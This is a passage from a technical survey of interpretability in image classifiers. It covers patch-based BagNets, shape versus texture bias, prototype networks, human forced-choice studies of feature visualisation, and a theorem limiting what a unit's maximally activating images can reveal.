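The next test used a texture-synthesis program to scramble the images, keeping roughly the same local features but putting them in different places. People found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The program matches statistics of a network's hidden activations, which may make the test easier for a network than for a person. It also doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, so the result can't be extended to them.

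A more direct test measured whether distant patches interact. If a model only adds up patch scores, covering several well-separated patches together should lower the logit by the sum of the separate drops:

S(x) − S(x with all covered) = Σ [S(x) − S(x with pᵢ covered)]

Suppose instead that a network adds 4 to the "bicycle" logit only if it finds both a wheel and a frame. Covering either one lowers the logit by 4, so the separate drops add up to 8, but covering both together lowers it by only 4. Brendel and Bethge covered about a quarter of each image and correlated the two sides of the equation. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

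Finally, the researchers used BagNet heatmaps to choose which parts of a photograph to hide from other networks. They covered the 100 highest-scoring patches of 8×8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and recorded the average probability that the networks still assigned to the leading class. A lower number means that the hidden patches mattered more to the network's decision. The comparison column gives the best result from four methods that had full access to the tested network's weights and gradients.

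| Tested network | Best BagNet heatmap | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |

The BagNets located important regions better than methods designed to explain the tested network, so the tested networks use many of the same regions. However, a network can rely on a dog's eye either as a local feature or as part of a face, and hiding the eye would lower its score either way. The deeper networks also kept more of their confidence when regions were hidden, which suggests they used more of the surrounding image.

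Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022), in *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, make the stronger claim that ordinary convolutional networks learn to label patches. They trained a standard ResNet18 only on small crops of pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures 32 pixels wide in ten classes. Each crop kept the label of its picture, so a piece of sky above a cat was labelled "cat". When they averaged the predictions over all the crops of a test picture, accuracy was 66.7% with 4×4 crops and 84.2% with 8×8 crops.

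Madala and colleagues argue that this works because patches make learning easier. A patch has far fewer pixels than a picture, and one CIFAR-10 picture contains 625 different 8×8 patches, so the network has more examples to learn from, and each is simpler. The labels are often wrong for individual patches, but averaging reduces the resulting errors. They also found that networks trained normally produced almost the same heatmaps as those trained on patches. This is good evidence that the networks find the same places informative, but they could still combine the information from those places differently.

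### Shape and texture

If networks relied on small patches, they might recognise objects by texture rather than overall shape. The best-known evidence that they do is the cue-conflict test by Geirhos and colleagues, which used style transfer to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People usually classified the images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify them by texture.

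Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test favoured this result. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for a network to detect. It also contained colours and pieces of outline from its source image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

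*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual score, which is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 classes, they recognised on average only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. These figures rose to 46% and 63% with separate, cleaner images for each cue, so many of the original pictures were poor examples of either cue.

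Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They disrupted shape by cutting photographs into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture by smoothing surfaces with a bilateral filter. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
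|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The basic ResNet50 lost far more from the 6×6 shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, and that better training reduces this reliance.

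This is evidence against a simple texture bias, but it is compatible with much of what Brendel and Bethge argued. A 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or part of a wheel, so patches can also provide evidence of local shape. The 6×6 shuffle would disrupt a BagNet too, because the shuffled pieces are about 37 pixels wide and only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely inside one piece. The 3×3 shuffle leaves over 40% of them intact. People can certainly recognise whole shapes, yet they kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, so little can be concluded from a high score on shuffled images.

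Doshi and colleagues tested more directly whether models use whole shapes, with pictures they call visual anagrams. An image generator produces 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a model has to use their arrangement to classify both correctly. With nine possible classes, guessing would get both pictures right in about 1.2% of pairs.

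The BagNets got between 1.4% and 5.5% of the pairs right, and a ResNet-50 got 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels reached 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of similar design trained to match images with text, reached 77.8%. The two transformers had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%. High accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises whole arrangements.

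Some of the difference could come from style. The anagrams look like paintings, and a model trained on captioned images has probably seen more paintings than one trained on ImageNet. But Doshi and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that got 61.1% of the pairs right. Its score fell sharply when they let each patch in a middle layer exchange information only with its close neighbours, but barely changed when they blocked the neighbours and left the distant connections, which a BagNet doesn't have.

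*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) adds evidence from the task of separating an object from its background. When the researchers randomised the textures, several recent transformers still contained the information needed for this task. The researchers don't rule out that the models also use texture.

The inference from BagNets to ordinary networks therefore holds best for VGG-16 and less well for deeper convolutional networks. For transformers such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, a sum of small patches would miss much of what they can do. The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet50 relied more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images.

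### Finding another model's shortcuts

A BagNet can help researchers study another model even if the two work differently. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) used one to find patches that mislead a ResNet-50, which they treated as a black box. The shortcuts in the title are features that go along with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it.

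Both networks learned to decide whether a street scene contained a car, and both were right about 97% of the time. The BagNet used 17-pixel patches. The researchers then searched for shortcuts in three steps:

1. They ran the BagNet on the test images and kept the 1% of patches with the most evidence for "car".
2. They discarded every patch that contained part of a car, according to labels that marked what each pixel showed.
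3. They copied each remaining patch, pasted it into 198 positions in the same image, one at a time, and ran the ResNet-50 on the results.

The remaining patches showed things such as rubbish bins, kerbs and parts of buildings. The ResNet-50 wrongly reported a car in 10% of the test's car-free images before the pasting and in 20% afterwards. The BagNet's rate rose from 37% to 65%.

Pasting a patch also creates new edges, which could mislead a network whatever the patch contains. Rosenzweig and colleagues checked this by shuffling the patch's pixels or replacing them with their average colour. Both changes made the patches much less effective, so most of the effect came from what the patches showed. Random patches without cars also caused fewer errors than the selected ones.

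The ResNet-50 was most sensitive to patches pasted low in the image, where cars usually are, especially in the oncoming lane. Patches pasted above street level had almost no effect. A model that only averaged patch scores would give a rubbish bin nearly the same weight in the sky as on the road. The ResNet-50 therefore shared some shortcuts with the BagNet but also used position. The method can't find shortcuts that depend on position or on arrangements larger than a patch, because the BagNet can't learn them.

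### Prototype networks

A BagNet shows how much evidence a patch provides, but not why. ProtoPNet gives a reason by comparing each patch with examples from the training set. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced it in *This Looks Like That* (2018) with a network that identifies 200 species of bird. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) describes it as the standard network of its kind.

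The network's convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7×7 grid, with a list of 128 to 512 activations in each cell. A prototype is another list of the same length, and each species has ten. For a prototype p, the network finds the most similar cell z and computes

g = max over z of log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the squared distance is 10, the similarity is about 0.1. At a squared distance of 1 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.40. The logit for a species is a weighted sum of the similarities to all the prototypes.

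In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of that species and 1.447 to one of a Brewer's sparrow. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With these weights and only these two prototypes, the logit would be 3.954 − 0.72 = 3.23 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 1.98 = −0.53 for the Brewer's sparrow.

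Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and prototypes together, with the aim that the network classifies the birds correctly and that each photograph has a cell close to a prototype of its own species and none close to prototypes of other species. Next, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training photograph of its species, so that every prototype corresponds to a real patch. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the last layer. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of similar networks without prototypes.

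The explanation for a bird then consists of pairs of patches, one from the new photograph and one from a training photograph, with a similarity for each pair. These similarities determine the logit. But a cell in the 7×7 grid can have a receptive field that covers much of the photograph, so the displayed patch may leave out pixels that affected the similarity. As *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) explains, a separate method has to turn the map of similarities into a map of important pixels before the program can crop the patch. A BagNet doesn't have this problem, because each of its neurons receives input only from a small patch.

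### When similar patches look different

Two patches can have similar activations in the network without looking alike to a person. Brendel and Bethge raised this objection to prototype networks. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested it in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with two experiments on ProtoPNets trained on the same bird dataset.

In the first, they took a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a head prototype. They then used gradient steps to find a small change to the photograph, of at most 8 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255, that would move the match elsewhere. The new photograph looked the same, and the network still classified it correctly but now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before.

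Such a change is unlikely to occur by accident, but the second experiment used JPEG compression, which is much more common. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. When they tested the network on compressed photographs of the first group, it found strong matches that looked sensible. When they gave it the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same, the similarities and the accuracy both dropped sharply. The network had learned to use compression artefacts as evidence for a species, even though its explanations showed pairs of matching bird parts.

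Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) takes another approach, altering properties such as colour, texture and shape and measuring how much the similarity changes. This could show a user that two heads match because of their colour rather than the shape of the beak. The method only works for properties that someone thought to test, so it would detect the effect of compression only if compression were one of them.

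PIP-Net, a prototype network that Nauta and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to group patches that people would also see as similar. Training uses two altered copies of each photograph and teaches the network to assign matching patches in both copies to the same prototype. The last layer has no negative weights and most are zero, so the score for a class is a sum over the few relevant prototypes found in the image. If the network finds none for any class, every class scores zero and it can leave the image unclassified.

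The alterations determine which differences the network learns to ignore. If they change brightness but not compression, PIP-Net could still learn the shortcut in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. A BagNet could learn it too, since JPEG artefacts fit inside a 17-pixel patch. Its heatmap would show which patches supplied the evidence, but a person looking at them would see only feathers and not notice the artefacts.

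## Whether people can predict a unit's response from the pictures

A convincing explanation can still mislead people about what a network responds to, as the matching bird parts did when the network had learned to use compression artefacts. Researchers can check for this by showing people a unit's pictures and asking them to predict how the unit will respond to new images.

### Understanding as prediction

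One standard for whether a person understands a unit is whether they can predict its activation on images they haven't seen. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues use this standard in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) to prove limits on what feature visualisation can reveal. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives a practical reason for it. Nobody can list the necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories, so researchers measure how often people pick the right image instead of trying to define what makes a unit interpretable.

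People can correctly predict a unit's response while being wrong about what the unit detects. The unit in the earlier example responds strongly to grass and only slightly to dogs. Someone who thought it was a dog detector would still correctly choose a dog on grass over an empty beach. Only a harder comparison, such as a dog on sand against grass with no dog, would reveal the mistake.

Predicting a unit's activation also doesn't reveal what the rest of the network uses the unit for. Geirhos and colleagues give an example from neuroscience in which units that looked like edge detectors turned out to detect whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. Researchers discovered this only when they examined the units' outgoing connections.

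### The forced-choice task

Most of the experiments use a forced-choice task. For each unit, a participant sees up to nine reference images that activate it strongly and up to nine that activate it weakly. Between the two sets are two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant picks the photograph they think activates the unit more and rates their confidence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

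In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used this task to compare synthesised references with real photographs. They tested channels of InceptionV1, averaging each channel's activations over all positions, and made the synthesised images with the method from *Feature Visualization* (2017). Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

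| Experiment | References | Photographs | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second | One strong | 73% | 64% |

Without reference images, participants in the first experiment performed close to chance, so the synthesised images helped. But photographs helped more, although the researchers had included them only as a baseline. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster.

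People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the gap. A poor choice of units doesn't explain it either, because synthesised images were not significantly more helpful for units chosen for looking easy to interpret than for random units.

Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthesised images were, and a few found them exhausting. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't explain how the participants had done it.

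### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

Synthesised images are supposed to help people work out which part of a photograph a unit responds to, because gradient ascent adds only details that raise the unit's activation. This task doesn't test that advantage directly.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this by covering parts of photographs. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and covered a square of 90×90 pixels in each with a uniform colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

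The researchers recruited 323 people online and tested 18 units. Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthesised images | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthesised images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

All four kinds of reference helped a little, and none was significantly better than the others, so the synthesised images showed no sign of their expected advantage over photographs. Simple rules that ignored the unit did almost as well. Choosing the copy where the square hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy where it covered the more uniform area.

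The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants, so the participants don't seem to have been careless. The task may have been too coarse to reveal a difference between the references. A 90-pixel square covers about 16% of a 224×224 image, so it can hide a whole head when the unit responds only to an eye. Participants tended to do better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more.

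### Nine networks and harder test images

Newer networks could plausibly be easier to interpret than InceptionV1, because networks trained on more data tend to classify images more as people do, and larger networks have less need to store several features in one unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by running the forced-choice task on nine networks. These ranged in size from InceptionV1 to a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters, about 13 times as many as InceptionV1. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

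More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The ConvNeXt and a vision transformer scored somewhat lower.

Photographs were also more helpful than synthesised images for all seven convolutional networks. The researchers didn't synthesise images for the two transformers because there was no generally accepted method. Synthesised images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but photographs were still more helpful than synthesised images for that network.

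These scores come from the easiest possible test, because the new photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with test images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthesised images. An image at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more than 99% of images do, so participants understood the unit's behaviour over only a tiny part of its range.

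One objection is that the harder test images might show a different facet of the unit from the references. The researchers consider this unlikely because each unit's activations formed one smooth distribution, with no separate peak at the top, but a smooth distribution can still contain several facets. If cats usually gave activations between 5 and 10 and cars between 3 and 8, the two groups would overlap with no visible gap, and references taken from the highest activations would show only cats.

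### An automatic version of the task

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to estimate how similar two images look to people.

Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. For a new photograph q, the program calculates its average similarity to each set and takes the difference:

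Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

If q⁺ is the right answer and q⁻ the wrong one, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here σ is a function that turns 0 into 0.5 and large positive numbers into values close to 1. The constant α controls how quickly σ rises towards 1, and the researchers set it using 5% of the units that people had already judged. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

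Suppose the right photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the wrong photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1. If α is 6, p is σ(2.4), or about 0.92.

Across units, the correlation between the automatic scores and people's accuracy was 0.80. The researchers estimated that a perfect measure could reach only 0.82, because so few people had judged each unit. Across networks, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers then used the score to choose new units that should be especially easy or hard, and tested 236 people on them. People did best on the "easy" units, worst on the "hard" ones and in between on random units.

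DreamSim works only from a unit's images and can't describe what the unit detects. Its success suggests that forced-choice accuracy mostly reflects how much a unit's extreme images look alike. This similarity is useful to know, but people can match similar pictures without a clear idea of what the unit responds to.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the automatic score to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 scoring highest. Much of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern during training. Its score peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the images, then fell as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learned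 simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaced them with more complex ones.

Units in wider layers also scored higher, as expected under the superposition hypothesis, although wider layers may differ in other ways. But in a first, exploratory comparison, sparse autoencoder features scored no better overall than the original units.

### Choosing correctly by elimination

The formula also shows how someone could choose correctly without learning anything from the strongly activating references. In the example above, suppose uninformative images replace those references, so that both photographs are equally similar to them. The wrong photograph still resembles the weakly activating references more (0.45 versus 0.3), which gives a 0.71 probability of a correct choice. Similarly, a person who sees corn in the weakly activating images and in one of the new photographs can infer that the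 other photograph is probably the answer.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (May 2026), measures this effect. The researchers kept the weakly activating references and replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. If people needed the strong references, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

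In the 2023 experiments, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. These scores aren't directly comparable, because elimination helped people more with ResNet-50. People scored 23 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and 26 to 27 points above the baseline for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking.

The new ranking depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its baseline of 60%, which is about 58% of the 40 points available. ViT-B/32 scores 26.4 points above its baseline of 53.6%, which is about 57% of the 46.4 available. The control is therefore good evidence that a gap of three points between networks means little, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

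Elimination can't explain the advantage of photographs over synthesised images. In some of Borowski and colleagues' conditions, participants saw no weakly activating references, and they still did better with photographs.

### Where is the feature, and what is it?

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice, in which participants could eliminate the wrong photograph, with two other tasks. In both, participants see a MACO image of one feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and RISE heatmaps showing where it is active in those photographs. In the location task, they click where they expect the feature to be in a new photograph. In the naming task, they describe the feature in a few words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

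The researchers score a click by comparing it with a RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked pixel, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. The score is

- 0.5·p/m, if p is less than m
- 0.5 + 0.5·(p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores about 1. If 80% of the pixels are below the mean, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75 and a click at the 40th scores 0.25.

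They score descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is how closely a description matches small crops around the feature in the nine photographs, as measured by CLIP. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured by a language model.

The study compares six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, meaning large models trained for general use. Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each model because single units may be polysemantic. For each of 559 photographs, they found the three features that mattered most to each model's classification. This gave about 6,000 features, compared with 767 units in the 2023 study. The results come from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

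| Model | Location score (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, a model of the same size, on location, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility were small in absolute terms, but the scores only ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and CLIP gives a similarity of about 0.19 even to a description paired with images of a different feature. Six other vision-language models also gave ViT-B higher plausibility scores than the four foundation models.

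ViT-B's lead on the location task is less secure. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, the lead shrank from about six points to less than two, with ViT-B at 73.8%, DINOv3 at 72.4% and CLIP at 72.2%.

Participants may also be able to score well on the location task without understanding the feature, simply by clicking on the main object, because features that matter to a classification often lie there. A control group that clicked without seeing any explanation would show how well people can score without one, as the group without references did in the occlusion experiment.

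### Confidence and accuracy

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last on location and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of the descriptions (0.34 for plausibility and 0.30 for agreement).

Whether people can predict a unit's response matters for much of the evidence in feature visualisation, because researchers often judge a unit interpretable when its pictures make sense to them. But someone can be sure that a feature means "dog's ear" and be wrong. Colin and colleagues point out that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

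### Locality as a predictor

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of a model that go along with its scores. The strongest was locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. They measured it with the Hoyer index. For a heatmap x with n pixels, the index is

H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the heatmap values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the heatmap 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 1, the heatmap 1, 1, 0, 0 gives about 0.59, and 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 0.

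Across the six models, the correlation with average locality was 0.91 for the location score, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. A small active region gives people something definite to look at, such as a wheel or an ear. If most of the image is active, they have to guess what its parts have in common.

The Hoyer index doesn't depend on where the active pixels are, so 1, 0, 0, 1 scores the same as 1, 1, 0, 0. The researchers also measured how well the heatmaps compress, because scattered activity compresses badly. This second measure correlated significantly only with agreement, which suggests that having few active pixels may matter more than having them close together.

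The 2023 study had tested similar ideas on individual units and found no reliable link between people's accuracy and how localised or sparse a unit's activations were. The two results are compatible because the earlier study compared single units on the forced-choice task, while the later one compared the averages of six models on different tasks, using features from sparse autoencoders. A property can predict accuracy across models without predicting it across the units within a model. With only six models, the later result could also be due to something else that varies with locality.

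How a model groups objects may help explain how well people can predict its units' responses. People tended to predict better for models whose broad similarity judgements matched human judgements, for example on whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, made no clear difference.

DINOv3 offers some evidence that training can make features both more local and easier to interpret. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and the model scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on location. But CLIP did just as well on location without that kind of training.

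Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability didn't correlate with performance on classification, segmentation or grouping parts of an object, but six models are too few to rule out a relationship. The correlations with classification and segmentation were all negative (−0.48 to −0.77), in line with the 2024 finding that more accurate networks tend to be harder to interpret.

### Could synthesised images still be useful?

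Most of the experiments comparing photographs with synthesised images used a synthesis method from 2017, and newer methods may do better. Fel and colleagues repeated the occlusion task with 174 people, using MACO images for the output units of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than people who saw images made with the 2017 method, who did no better than people who saw no images. The study didn't include photographs as references, so it can't show whether MACO images help as much as photographs do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes repeating the experiment with meaningful directions, such as the concepts that CRAFT finds, instead of single units.

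Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge images from VITAL and older methods. Participants rated how well an image matched a class name, or how well it matched the real patches that most activated a unit. VITAL scored highest on both, but a close match is partly to be expected because it uses real reference images. A third task gives better evidence. Participants described images of classes without knowing the names, and their descriptions were much closer to the true class with VITAL. This shows that people can recognise what the images depict, which is easier than predicting how a unit will respond to something new.

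The 2026 study used MACO, so it avoids the criticism that its synthesised images were out of date. But every participant saw the MACO image alongside photographs and heatmaps, so the results don't show whether the MACO image helped.

Another defence of synthesised images is that the forced-choice task favours photographs. The reference and test photographs are both extreme, so they are likely to share backgrounds, lighting and other details that a synthesised image lacks. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. The 2023 experiments also weaken this defence, because synthesised images became almost useless when the test photographs were less extreme.

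Colin and colleagues address part of this objection. They chose their test photographs at random from broad categories, then looked for the features that mattered in each one, so the photographs weren't selected for extreme activation. But the features were present in every test photograph, so participants never had to recognise that a feature was absent. The study also didn't test unnatural images, where a synthesised picture might be a better guide than a photograph.

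Researchers who use synthesised images often recommend showing them together with real examples. Fel and colleagues describe their images as a complement to other methods, and *Feature Visualization* used photographs to check what its synthesised images suggested. In the most direct test of this combination, the 2021 occlusion experiment, participants were about as accurate with five photographs and four synthesised images as with nine photographs. But that experiment used the 2017 method and a task on which no kind of reference helped much.

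The 2026 study presents the pictures in the recommended way, but it has no condition in which people see only the photographs and heatmaps. Running the location and naming tasks with and without the MACO image would show whether the synthesised image adds anything to what people learn from the photographs.

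## What a maximum can and cannot say about a function

The forced-choice experiments measured how well people predict a unit's response in practice. Geirhos and colleagues also worked out how much anyone could predict from synthesised images in principle. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image x and returns an activation f(x) between 0 and 1. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict f(x) for an image they haven't seen.
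2. At best, feature visualisation gives four facts about the unit: the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the two activations.
3. Many functions share these four facts but differ almost everywhere else.
4. The pictures for all these functions are identical. Anyone who relies on the pictures alone must therefore make the same predictions for all of them, and will be badly wrong about at least one.

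The second premise is generous to feature visualisation, because a real search can stop at an image that is only better than its neighbours.

### An image with one pixel

Suppose an image is a single pixel whose brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare these two units:

| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late riser, x¹⁰ | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 1 |
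| Early riser, 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ | 0 | 0.944 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |

Both units have their lowest activation for a black pixel and their highest for a white one, so feature visualisation produces the same two pictures for both. Suppose someone who has seen only those pictures has to predict the activation for mid-grey. A prediction of 0 is almost exactly right for the late riser and wrong by almost 1 for the early riser. A prediction of 1 reverses these errors, and 0.5 is wrong by about 0.5 for both. Replacing the tenth power with the hundredth brings the gap between the units at mid-grey closer to 1, so no method of predicting from the extremes alone can guarantee an error below 1/2.

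Someone who never looks at the pictures can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 by always predicting the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, so the pictures add nothing to that guarantee.

The problem extends beyond mid-grey. Averaged over all shades, the late riser's activation is 0.09 and the early riser's is 0.91, so any set of predictions used for both units must be off by at least 0.41 on average for one of them.

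### The theorem

The general result covers images with any number of pixels. Let D be any rule that turns the four facts into a prediction D(x) for every image. For every function f in several broad classes, there is a function f′ in the same class that has the same four facts and satisfies

max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

For some image, the prediction is wrong by at least half the unit's range. A companion theorem shows that no rule can guarantee the right answer even on the easier task of saying whether an activation is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum.

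Extra knowledge about the function can help only if it greatly restricts what the function could be. The table shows the conditions under which reliable prediction is possible, according to Geirhos and colleagues.

| What is known about the function | Can the extremes predict its value, even roughly? | Can they predict whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
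| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits its training data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never changes direction (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
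| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Two very small networks account for several of these rows. ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 up to mid-grey and then rises in a straight line to 1. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) rises in a straight line to 1 at mid-grey and then stays there. Each uses one ReLU, has two linear pieces and never falls as the pixel gets brighter. At mid-grey, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

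These functions have a maximum slope of 2. If we knew that the slope never exceeded 1, the function would have to be a straight line from 0 to 1, and its extremes would determine the whole function. Knowing that a function is convex can lower the guaranteed error from a half to a quarter of the range at most, because the straight line x and ReLU(2x − 1) are both convex but give 0.5 and 0 at mid-grey.

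The linear row depends on how we limit the pixels. The unit with weights 3 and 4 from the earlier section and a unit with weights 6 and 1 both score 7 for two white pixels and 0 for two black ones. If only the first pixel is white, they score 3 and 6, which lie on opposite sides of the midpoint. If we instead limit the input's length to 1, the best input is a scaled copy of the weights, and multiplying it by its score gives back the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make linear functions predictable in this way. This isn't a general solution for deep units, because they aren't linear.

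### How ordinary networks process synthesised images

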